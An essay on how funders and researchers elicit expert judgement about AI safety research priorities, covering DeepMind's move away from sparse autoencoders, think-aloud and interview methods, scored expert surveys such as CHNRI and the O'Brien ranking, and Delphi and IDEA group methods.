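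The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier limited to one latent failed to fit its training examples. With about 20 latents, it fitted them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team suspected the comparison was unfair because it hadn't trained the autoencoders on the model's own conversations, but further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. Other projects were meanwhile reporting disappointing results on different tasks, and the team decided to change research direction.

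An interviewer would want to know which of these findings led to the decision. Smith and colleagues write that their own results were "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cite failed attempts elsewhere to steer models and remove knowledge from them, known defects in the latents, and the small number of successes, which came mostly from niche or contrived settings. They argue that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find something autoencoders do better than simpler methods.

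They also say fairly clearly what would have changed their minds. An autoencoder that came close to the probe while working in a different way would have counted as a good sign. They would consider returning to the work if someone made real progress on the core defects, or they found an especially important and tractable direction within it. They credit the autoencoders with quickly revealing spurious patterns in their data, such as a difference in how often prompts ended in brackets, but think they could probably have found these by other means.

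Some of the supporting evidence is less independent than it may look. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one of the parallel projects, found that simple methods matched autoencoders even where the autoencoders had first looked promising. Two of its authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, are from the DeepMind team, so a funder shouldn't count it as a separate group reaching the same view, though the overlap doesn't make the result wrong. The researchers don't seem to have gone looking for a failure. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that they had wanted autoencoders to win and that promising results misled them several times until they tried hard to find a strong competitor.

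The discussion under the announcement includes details that the team had left out. One of the DeepMind researchers wrote there that team members disagreed about how much the harmful-intent result should count, and described that result as one factor among several, though "a more emotionally salient one, obviously". An interviewer would ask more about this, because people are often wrong about how much each fact influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson found, and a vivid disappointment in one's own experiment could easily weigh more than a list of other people's failures.

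Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, accepted the results but thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from them. He argued that even if an autoencoder perfectly separated every concept in a model, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might still not beat an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about autoencoders. He also thought that when obvious methods from outside interpretability win, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole. He would rather see a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

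The DeepMind researcher replied that if the argument for autoencoders is that they are useful, then failing at a useful task counts against them, whatever the cause. This seems right for the decision the team had to make. But Marks's objection matters to anyone who wants to reuse the team's judgement, because a funder who accepts his reading would cut funding for more than autoencoders. Marks could raise the objection only because the team had published its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

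The announcement leaves several of the interviewer's questions unanswered. It names some alternatives, including comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, but doesn't explain why these looked more promising. It also doesn't say how close to the probe's performance would have been good enough. Smith and colleagues say they have become less confident in their original argument for why autoencoders might do well at this task, but it is unclear whether their doubts began before or after they saw the results. Earlier doubts would make the experiment a weaker test than it looked, while later ones may partly be an excuse for a method they liked.

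It would be harder to get good answers now. In December 2025 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which turns the team's change of direction into general advice. Researchers should choose concrete test tasks that stand in for the safety problem they care about, put a time limit on open-ended exploration, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported this with a newer example from Anthropic, where a simple method of steering a model had worked better than complex ones. If interviewed today, team members might describe the change they made in March as the first application of a principle that they only wrote down nine months later.

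None of this shows whether the decision was good, since no second DeepMind team stayed with autoencoders for comparison. One commenter on the December post argues that people can hardly ever say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and imagines Newton having to do so before he had worked out mechanics. If that is right, requiring young methods to be useful already will sometimes lead researchers to abandon good ones. The team could reply that many people had by then done a lot of work on autoencoders, so it was reasonable to expect results even from a young method.

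### Thinking aloud while choosing

The simplest protection against hindsight is to record people before they know how things turn out. In a think-aloud study, the experimenter gives someone a task and asks her to say whatever passes through her mind while she does it. She practises on an easy puzzle first. If she falls silent, the experimenter says only "keep talking".

The researcher doesn't ask Ruth to explain her thinking. Ericsson and Simon thought that thinking aloud barely disturbs a person's thoughts. If Ruth is already thinking in words, she only has to say them. If she is picturing a graph, she has to put it into words, which slows her down but shouldn't change what she thinks about. To explain her thinking, though, she would have to look for reasons, check that they make sense and fit them together for a listener. She wouldn't otherwise have these thoughts, and they may change what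 she decides.

Thinking aloud while reading a proposal for a new monitoring tool, Ruth might say, "Forty alarms a day. Who's reading those? Same problem as the Boston project. What's the budget?" Asked afterwards why she rejected the proposal, she might say that it had a high rate of false positives. That explanation is tidier and may be true, but the funder would not learn from it that Ruth was thinking about the people who would read the alarms, or that she had an earlier project in mind.

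With transcripts of Ruth reading twenty proposals, the funder could label each remark (doubts the team, recalls an earlier project, asks about cost) and see which kinds come before a rejection. Klein and MacGregor point out that whoever does the labelling needs a theory of what matters, because a transcript doesn't come with categories. They also note that experts are difficult to record because they work quickly and automatically on familiar tasks, and say less than they would about an unfamiliar one. The funder might get more from Ruth by giving her proposals slightly outside her usual area.

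Thinking aloud suits some research decisions better than others. Ruth can think aloud into a recorder for the half hour it takes her to read a proposal, but her move into monitoring took most of a year and happened partly in conversations, on walks and while she was working on something else. Klein and MacGregor gave up on think-aloud reports for a similar reason: unusual fires can't be scheduled. So a funder could record Ruth thinking aloud about proposals and next experiments, and interview her about changes of direction after they happen.

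The funder can also record researchers with poor track records and students with none, though people rarely use this advantage of the method. If good and bad choosers both ask about the budget first, that habit doesn't explain why the good ones choose better. In a study of tank platoon leaders, Klein's colleagues compared how instructors and students read the same situation, and showed that the instructors were more sensitive to the details. The funder could compare transcripts in the same way, then review the recordings in three years, when some of the proposals will have succeeded or failed.

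### What researchers write about their own choices

Many researchers write their own accounts of how they choose. LessWrong lists about thirty posts under research taste, and other accounts appear on researchers' own sites. One of the most detailed is by Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team. In 2025 he divided taste into several parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is exciting or likely to be a distraction. A conceptual framework is an explicit understanding of how things in the field work, which a researcher can use to explain or overrule an intuition. Strategic judgement is a sense of which problems matter and what others have already tried. He also includes conviction, which keeps people going through setbacks, but warns that they usually acquire it well before their intuitions are good enough to justify it.

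The division helps in planning an interview. Ruth could write out much of her conceptual framework. She could also list the problems she thinks matter and explain why. To learn about her intuition, the funder would do better to show her cases and watch what she does.

Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which starts out guessing badly and improves with feedback. Feedback on a choice of project is slow, so a learner needs other sources. A mentor's answers are like labelled examples, and published papers are like a large but skewed dataset, since failed projects seldom become papers. He recommends writing down predictions and going back to them. He has the impression that his own intuitive recommendations do fairly well, but he doesn't give a count.

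In this account, feelings such as excitement, boredom and distaste for messy results play a large part in how Nanda judges research. The autoencoder announcement, by contrast, consists almost entirely of test results and arguments. The decision behind it may have been more explicit than most, but I suspect researchers tend to leave such feelings out when they justify a decision in public. The remark about emotional salience came up only in an informal exchange.

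Paul Christiano, an alignment theorist, describes something closer to a procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a way of training an AI system, looks for a plausible story in which the training produces a dangerously misaligned system, and revises the proposal to rule that story out. Unlike most accounts of taste, this one gives steps that someone else could follow. They would still have to judge which proposals are worth starting from and which stories are plausible, and Christiano's experience presumably helps him do both.

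In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei puts conceiving and choosing ideas first among four research skills and says that he likes simple, general topics. He does not explain how he recognises these qualities in a half-formed idea. Ethan Perez's 2024 account of how he selects alignment projects has an advantage here because it is a conversation with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, who can ask what he means when he says something vague.

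All of these people are describing their habits from memory. Thomas Kwa's research journal, which he published with Adrià Garriga-Alonso in 2023, records choices as they happen, so later results can't colour the earlier entries. Journals still leave things out, since people don't write down what seems obvious to them, and someone who expects readers may make his thinking look more careful than it was. But Kwa's journal would make an excellent timeline for a critical decision interview. The interviewer could point to the day when an experiment disappeared from the plan and ask what happened.

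Readers of such accounts also hear mostly from people whose research went well. Suppose 200 researchers back long shots on instinct and 10 of them succeed. If those 10 write essays about trusting their instincts, a student will read about none of the 190 failures. She also won't find out whether cautious researchers did better. The autoencoder announcement is valuable partly because its authors were explaining a bet that had disappointed them. A funder collecting accounts could ask for more about disappointing bets, or ask researchers to write about their current projects before anyone knows the results.

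### Scoring ideas against a mentor's scores

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, proposed ways to practise judging research ideas. In the first exercise, a learner lists her ideas and asks a mentor she respects to rate each one. She will learn more if she scores the ideas herself before she sees the mentor's ratings.

Suppose a student and Ruth each score ten of the student's ideas, and they roughly agree about seven. The student gave an 8 to a plan for a larger benchmark, but Ruth gives it a 3 because, she says, two companies will have built one by the spring. The student gave a 3 to a dull-looking study of why monitors raise false alarms, but Ruth gives it a 9 because three other projects are waiting for the answer. By discussing the ideas they disagree about, the student learns facts that Ruth might not have mentioned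 if asked for general advice.

Nanda recommends something similar for everyday advice. Before asking a mentor a question, the learner predicts the answer and the reasoning behind it. If the answer surprises her, she repeats the mentor's argument in her own words and asks what she has missed. This is also a good way to elicit a judgement, since Ruth may find it much easier to correct a wrong account of her reasons than to explain them from scratch.

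Olah says that a mentor's rating is generally worse feedback than trying the idea, but that a learner can get far more of it. If an experiment takes a month (about 720 hours) and Ruth can rate ten ideas in an hour, the student gets her ratings 7,200 times as fast as experimental results. Olah thinks exercises like this improved his own taste and helped some of the people he mentored, though he says he is hardly an expert.

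The ratings can also mix up two questions. Olah advises people not to force themselves to work on something that bores them, even if they believe it is more important, because they will be much less effective. So when Ruth gives an idea a 4, she may mean that it is a poor idea, or that it is a poor idea for this student. If anyone else is going to use her ratings, she should give a separate score for each.

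A bigger problem is that the student is learning to agree with Ruth, who may be wrong. If Daniel rated the same list, the student would see which opinions are Ruth's alone, but not who is right. To find that out, somebody has to try the ideas, and people naturally try the ones with high scores. Suppose Ruth rates 100 ideas, and her students try the top ten and find that six work. They have then learned something about her high scores but nothing about the other ninety ideas. Where the ideas are small enough to test in a week, the students could also try five of the ninety, chosen at random.

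## Surveys that ask experts to score research areas

One expert can rate ten of a student's ideas in an hour, but nobody knows a hundred research areas well, so a funder comparing that many usually surveys specialists. The organisers list the areas, the specialists score the ones they know, and the organisers average the scores. O'Brien and colleagues ran such a survey on AI safety and security research between December 2024 and March 2025, and published enough of their numbers for readers to test the ranking themselves.

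### How the survey worked

They took much of their list from a 2024 review of open problems in making language models safe, then revised it with the help of about 15 experts. The final list had 105 technical areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written papers in those areas, and 53 answered.

Respondents chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and read a short description of every area in them. They rated each area's importance and tractability, or chose "I don't know". The statement on importance was about the benefit of "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area and implementing the resulting solutions", while the statement on tractability was only about "significant, measurable advancements" from the $10 million.

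The two statements don't quite match, because importance is about solving the whole area and tractability is about making some progress in it. This hardly matters for tests of whether a model can help a hacker, because each new test is useful on its own. But a method for eliciting latent knowledge that works half the time might be almost useless if nobody can tell when it has worked. Daniel could honestly give that area a 5 for importance and a 4 for tractability and still expect the $10 million to prevent no harm.

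Because the scale records strength of agreement, it also mixes up confidence with size of benefit. A researcher who is certain that an area would reduce the risk by a modest but significant amount should strongly agree. Another who thinks the area has a one in three chance of removing most of the risk might choose "neutral", even though the reduction she expects on average is larger.

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area, but spread them unevenly. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden capabilities, while 29 areas got two or fewer ratings on at least one question. O'Brien and colleagues left those 29 out of the ranking. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and safety in systems other than language models. Tests of whether a model can do AI research were also left out, though OpenAI and Anthropic now publish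 their own measurements on that subject. An area's absence from the ranking therefore doesn't mean that experts thought little of it.

### What came out on top and what looked too hard

O'Brien and colleagues list these fifteen areas as most promising. Some names are simplified here, and the number of ratings is in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
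| 1 | Forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for knowledge useful in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
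| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how agents cooperate and compete | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems with several agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced models | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
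| 11 | Safety and unexpected behaviour when agents interact | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 12 | Mechanisms and limits of reasoning in language models | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

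Most of these are ways of measuring or monitoring AI systems. Deep learning theory ranked at the bottom, and research on how training algorithms find good solutions got the lowest score, 4.67. The two-year deadline probably explains some of this, because a team can deliver a new test in two years but may need ten to develop a theory.

O'Brien and colleagues also report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. They consider this a strong signal for funders, but it seems weaker than that, because someone who rates about ten areas in her own specialty will very likely find at least one both important and tractable.

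A separate table lists nine areas (eight according to the summary) that respondents thought important but much less tractable. The gap is widest for controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Securing the hardware and software supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00, and stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere scored 4.00 and 2.75. Six of the nine areas are security engineering. The others are latent knowledge, a scheme for using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones, and the limits of reasoning in language models, which is also twelfth in the list of most promising areas.

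A low tractability score could mean that $10 million is too little, that two years is too short, or that nobody has a good idea. A larger, longer grant could solve the first two problems, but not the third. The larger programmes that O'Brien and colleagues recommend therefore suit security engineering better than latent knowledge, where researchers may still be missing the central idea.

Respondents agreed most about detecting hidden capabilities, followed by the security of multi-agent systems. They disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety engineers can prove mathematically. Twelve people rated that area's tractability, and only one set of ratings fits the published mean (3.33) and variance (2.97): five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. Most of these people felt strongly one way or the other. A funder who saw only the mean could mistake this for general indifference and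 miss the most useful next step, which is to ask the people who gave 5s and 1s for their reasons.

The five areas with the closest agreement are all among the fifteen most promising. This is partly because ratings can't vary much when their average is near the top of the scale. Nine ratings that average 4.67 can't have a variance above 1, while ratings that average 3 can have a variance above 4.

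### How much the ranking depends on single ratings and on the scale

The top area's promise score is 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, but only three people rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, it would have scored 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.4 and ranked sixth. A one-point change in one person's importance rating moves this area's score by about 1.4, compared with less than 0.3 for hidden capabilities, which has sixteen ratings.

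Averages of a few ratings are more likely to be extremely high or low by chance. The three highest-ranked areas and the three lowest each had three or four ratings per question, while the five areas with about fifteen ranked between 6th and 25th. All five belong to the same category, so they may be similarly promising, but we would also see this pattern if chance had pushed many areas to the top or bottom of the ranking.

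The ranking also depends on where the scale starts. O'Brien and colleagues number the answers from 1 to 5, but they could just as well have numbered them from 0 to 4. On the published scale, the limits of reasoning (5.00 × 3.50 = 17.50) are just ahead of evaluation methodology (4.14 × 4.20 = 17.40). If the same answers are numbered from 0, evaluation methodology moves ahead, with 3.14 × 3.20 = 10.05 against 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00. This happens because multiplication penalises areas with uneven scores more when the numbers are smaller.

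The ranking would not make sense if answers were scored from −2 to 2, though that is a natural scale for disagreement and agreement. The area in last place would get −1.00 × −0.67 = 0.67, because two negative numbers make a positive one, and would overtake areas that respondents had rated higher on both questions. Multiplication works for a probability and an amount of harm because zero means none of either, but any number assigned to "strongly disagree" is arbitrary.

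The list of fifteen also contains a slip. O'Brien and colleagues say they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but the interaction of agents averages 3.86 on tractability and the limits of reasoning averages 3.50. The list leaves out two areas that meet the rule, which are how transparency and communication affect cooperation between agents (4.00 and 4.25) and designing AI for people with different values (4.00 and 4.00). Applying the rule would swap these two for the two that miss the cut-off, so the list would still have fifteen areas.

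Most of these problems do not undermine Ruth's case for monitoring. Monitoring scored higher than latent knowledge on both importance (4.67 against 4.25) and tractability (4.22 against 3.25), so it ranks higher whether the scale starts at 0 or 1. Only nine people rated one area and eight the other, though that is better than three raters.

### Scoring against several criteria

Health researchers have run surveys like this for almost twenty years and have found better ways to handle some of these problems. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed its method between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank funding. More than 200 published studies have used it, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*.

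Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, describe how it works and review its first 50 uses. The organisers begin by stating the health problem, who should benefit, how soon, how much risk the funder will accept and what kind of return it wants. They ask researchers to propose ideas, merge the duplicates and keep up to 200. A group of experts then scores every idea against each criterion. The standard criteria ask:

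- whether the research can answer its question
- whether the answer would lead to something that works
- whether anyone could deliver it to the people who need it
- how much of the disease it could remove
- whether it would make health more equal

Under the scoring rules in *Ideometrics*, an expert answers 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 if she is undecided, and leaves a blank if she doesn't know enough to judge. The organisers then calculate two things:

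Criterion score = sum of the answers ÷ number of answers given

Priority score = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the criterion scores and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. People outside the research community can choose the weights and set a minimum for any criterion.

Suppose our funder tries this with four experts and three criteria. (The answers are invented.)

| Criterion | Monitoring | Score | Latent knowledge | Score |
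|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the research succeed? | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, blank | 0.33 |
| Would AI companies use the result? | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.88 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, blank | 0.67 |
| Would it prevent much of the harm? | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, monitoring scores 0.75 and latent knowledge scores 0.67. If the funder gives preventing harm three times the weight of each of the other criteria, latent knowledge leads by 0.80 to 0.65. If the funder also requires at least 0.5 for the chance of success, latent knowledge is excluded regardless of the weights.

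The main advantage of scoring ideas on separate criteria, instead of giving each a single rating of importance, is that the funder can see where an idea is weak. The funder can also change the weights without going back to the experts, which keeps the funder's values separate from the experts' knowledge. Because CHNRI adds scores instead of multiplying them, the ranking doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

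Because the scores are added, however, an idea that scores 0 for answerability and 1 on the other four standard criteria still gets 0.8, even though nobody can do the research. The minimums are meant to catch such cases.

Groups often change or leave out parts of the method. About two-thirds of the first 50 exercises changed the criteria, and one used 13 criteria. Only 13 exercises involved outside stakeholders, so most groups skipped the step that keeps the experts' values from determining the result.

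The deadline also strongly affects which research scores highest. Most of the exercises looked for benefits within ten years, and research on getting existing treatments to more people often ranked at the top. Basic research did well when the deadline was longer and no good treatment existed. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* describes five exercises that the World Health Organization began in 2009, one for each main cause of child death. Experts in all five largely favoured research on health policy and health systems. The preference for tests and monitoring in the AI survey may similarly reflect its two-year deadline as much as the areas themselves.

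Some CHNRI studies publish a margin of error for each score, which would have helped readers of the AI survey. In *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine*, 34 experts scored 157 ideas. The best idea scored 0.903, with a 95% interval from 0.840 to 0.944, and the worst scored 0.408, with an interval from 0.324 to 0.489. The best is clearly ahead of the worst, but neighbouring ideas differ by only about 0.003 on average, so the difference between 40th and 50th place means little.

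None of this shows that CHNRI picks better research. Rudan and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the method, say it is popular because it is transparent, flexible and cheap, and acknowledge that it is very hard to evaluate how well such methods work. They also cite the idea that a diverse crowd often judges better than an expert. Crowds judge best when their members make different mistakes, but researchers in one field often make the same ones.

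### A 2026 survey of AI security projects

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, scored 68 projects for protecting AI systems and defending against attacks that use AI. Many of the projects are policies or institutions, such as a national strategy to deter the theft of AI models. At a workshop, 14 experts added to a draft list and then rated the importance of each project. Seven other experts rated the effort it would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts to do it. The authors, several of whom work for companies that sell related services, combined these into one number:

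Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 represents the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of its value. O'Brien and colleagues did not adjust for this, though their respondents may have considered how crowded an area was when they judged what additional money would do.

An ordinary rating scale has a ceiling, so Gekker and colleagues also converted importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts. A project of outstanding importance can then score ten times as much as one that is merely important.

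As a result, a project can score lower than another with worse ratings. The deterrence strategy came first for importance with 46.89, while confidential computing, which means running a model on hardware that keeps its weights secret during use, scored 42.73. Gekker and colleagues publish each project's average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) on the new scale, and with at most 14 raters, only one set of ratings fits both. Nine experts rated the deterrence strategy, giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Eleven rated confidential computing, giving it four 5s and seven 4s. On the original scale, confidential computing would win by 4.36 to 4.00, but on the new scale each 4 counts for only 10 and pulls the average down. If two of the experts who gave confidential computing a 4 had left the question blank, it would have scored 50 and come first.

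The cost-effectiveness ranking depends mostly on effort. Among the twenty projects with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which varies by a factor of around 500. Gekker and colleagues say that the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three inputs, so the seven people who judged effort largely decided the order. An online library of security resources came first, although it had the lowest importance score of the twenty. It may well be worth funding because it is cheap, but a funder should know that this is why it ranked first.

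The two surveys asked different questions, but their results agree that specialists probably think confidential computing is important and hard. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents gave it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. In the 2026 survey, it was rated among the most important of the twenty projects but had the lowest cost-effectiveness.

### Priorities without scores, and opinion polls

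Many documents about research priorities don't rank them. The best-known example in AI safety is probably *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of researchers in April 2025. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of competing AI companies and government institutes.

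The first edition sorted research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The second adds a fourth group, preparing society for failures and misuse, because recent incidents had convinced the contributors that prevention wasn't enough. It also lists about thirty priorities for policymakers under headings such as cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control.

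The contributors report a high level of agreement, but their list has no scores or ranking. For biological weapons, it includes filtering dangerous material out of training data, making models forget what they have learned, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The list doesn't help a funder who can afford only one of these to choose between them. But rival companies and governments may find it easier to sign a list that doesn't rank their preferred measures last.

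An unranked list can also give reasons. The contributors say that the science of preventing child sexual abuse material is fairly mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. In a survey, research on detecting such material might get a low tractability score because more research money wouldn't help much, and research on latent knowledge might get the same score because nobody knows how to do it. The funder should treat these cases very differently.

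In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how severe each risk is, who is vulnerable to it and who is responsible for it. The study doesn't cover how feasible or effective the remedies are, so it is evidence only about importance. The most severe risk might have no promising research against it, while a less severe one might be easy to address.

Broad opinion surveys inform funding decisions even less directly. In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About three-quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Someone who doubts that scaling will reach that goal might still think it deserves more work than anything else,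 and the answer doesn't indicate which alternative to fund or what $10 million would buy.

Broad questions get many more answers, because respondents don't have to be specialists. The AAAI panel could report the views of hundreds of people on a single question, while O'Brien and colleagues had three ratings for the importance of their top area. The larger sample often gives a more precise answer, but a funder choosing between two grants will usually find a rough answer to their specific question more useful than a precise answer to a vague one.

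### Reasons and directions that the scores leave out

Some of the written comments that O'Brien and colleagues collected from respondents matter as much as the scores. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help people build more capable AI, which could cancel out the safety benefit. Respondents rated importance only by how much harm a solution would prevent, so an area could carry this risk and still get a perfect importance score. The respondent suggested spending money on giving independent researchers and academics access to the most advanced models, which a rating could not express.

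Other respondents pointed out that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with ordinary surveillance, and wanted funders to favour arrangements outside direct government control. One respondent thought that finding hidden capabilities nobody expects would be much harder than confirming ones researchers already suspect. These comments could change which projects a funder chooses, even if the funder accepts every score in the table.

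Reasons also help people tell when a score is out of date. Suppose Ruth gives an area a 2 for tractability because outside researchers can't access the models they need. If a company opens up its models the next month, anyone who knows her reason can see that the score should rise without asking her again.

Respondents may interpret the same research area differently when they score it. "Eliciting latent knowledge", for example, includes many possible methods, and one respondent may score the best method while another scores the average. CHNRI reduces this problem by distinguishing between broad avenues of research, programmes of about five years, and questions that a single paper could answer.

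Directions that aren't on the list get no score. Respondents to the AI survey proposed 16 directions beyond the 105 listed, but nobody rated the additions. Newer directions are especially likely to be missing, because the organisers worked from published research and invited people who had published it. Gekker and colleagues reduced this problem by letting experts add projects before scoring, and CHNRI starts with an open call for ideas. But if a researcher thought of a direction last month, they may be the only person who knows it well enough to score it.

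## Group methods: separate ratings, discussion and revision

Specialists who answer a survey don't hear one another's reasons. When respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues disagreed about mathematically provable safety, neither side could find out what the other knew. A funder could arrange a meeting, but people there may defer to whoever is most famous or speaks first, and a junior researcher who has read the one relevant paper may keep quiet.

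Deference matters because averaging only cancels mistakes that experts don't share. If n experts each typically miss the right score by s, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

typical error of the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose ten experts each miss by about 1 point. If their errors are unrelated, their average misses by about 0.32. If discussion before rating raises the correlation between their errors to 0.3, the average misses by 0.61, and even a thousand experts would only bring that down to 0.55. Structured group methods are meant to let experts learn from each other while keeping their errors as uncorrelated as possible.

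### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would change warfare. Suppose our funder uses it to ask ten researchers how likely $10 million in funding is to produce a usable method for eliciting latent knowledge.

1. Each researcher answers alone and in writing, with reasons. Nobody has seen another answer yet, so the first speaker can't pull the rest along.
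2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names. People who had missed a fact can learn it, and they have to judge each argument without knowing whether a famous person made it.
3. The researchers answer again, still in private, so they can change their minds without admitting a mistake in front of colleagues. Those who remain far from the others explain why.
4. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out, then takes the median or mean. Because a formula combines the answers, the loudest expert doesn't get to announce what the group thinks.

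Suppose the first answers run from 5% to 60%, and Daniel gave the 60% because he knows of an encouraging result that nobody else mentioned. The group learns something if the others read his reason and raise their estimates. But if Daniel sees that the median is 15% and lowers his because he doesn't want to be the odd one out, the group loses its best information. The answers get closer together either way, so the funder can't tell from convergence alone whether the process worked. It helps to keep the first answers and ask people why they changed them.

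Delphi's record as a forecasting method is mixed. A panel that knows little about a subject may finish the process more confident but no better informed. The method can also take months, and experts can't easily ask each other what a written comment meant.

### Letting the experts talk between two private estimates

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) deals with that last problem by adding a conversation. Hemming and Burgman (2018), in *Who to Trust?*, present it to ecologists, who often have to make decisions before they have good data, for example about Australia's koala populations.

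The experts first investigate the question separately and write down an estimate. For a quantity, they usually give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. Thinking about both extremes first makes them less likely to settle on one number and stay close to it. They then discuss the estimates to clear up misreadings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert makes a second estimate in private, which limits the pressure to conform. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, sometimes giving more weight to experts with a better record.

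Most of these steps are older than IDEA, but the protocol combines them in a new way. It offers less anonymity than a classic Delphi, because experts who talk usually find out who holds which view, but it lets them catch misunderstandings quickly. If Ruth takes "usable method" to mean one that works on today's models, and Daniel takes it to mean one that would work on much more capable models, they will discover this within a minute of talking, whereas a written summary might only show that their numbers are far apart.

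*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) argues that structured protocols reduce bias and make judgements more accurate. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) says that natural resource managers still mostly rely on informal and untested methods, and attributes this to a shortage of worked examples. Joaquín Navajas and others found in 2018 that combining the conclusions of a few small debates gave more accurate answers than averaging the answers of a large crowd.

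Researchers can test methods like these on questions with a measurable answer, such as how many koalas live in a region. Nobody can measure how promising a research direction is in the same way, so the best a funder can usually do is check whether the process makes experts agree with experts who didn't take part.

### A Delphi study on forecasting AI progress

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a version of Delphi to decide what people who forecast AI should work on. They invited 32 experts in economics, technological forecasting and AI forecasting, and 15 took part. All 17 who didn't respond had published on the subject, but five of the participants had not. Those five helped to build forecasting platforms such as prediction markets, so the results may lean towards what practitioners want.

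In the first round, participants answered four open questions by email, including which research questions and methods researchers should prioritise. Four facilitators merged duplicates and sorted the answers into about 40 questions and 30 methods. They shared the lists in a document for anonymous discussion, but received only two minor comments. Twelve participants then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

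The experts gave these ratings only once, without seeing the group's scores or having a chance to revise their own, so the study left out the part of Delphi that is supposed to improve the final ratings. It was closer to a survey in which the experts write the options themselves. That is still useful, because participants' suggestions went on the list before the scoring began, which did not happen in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues.

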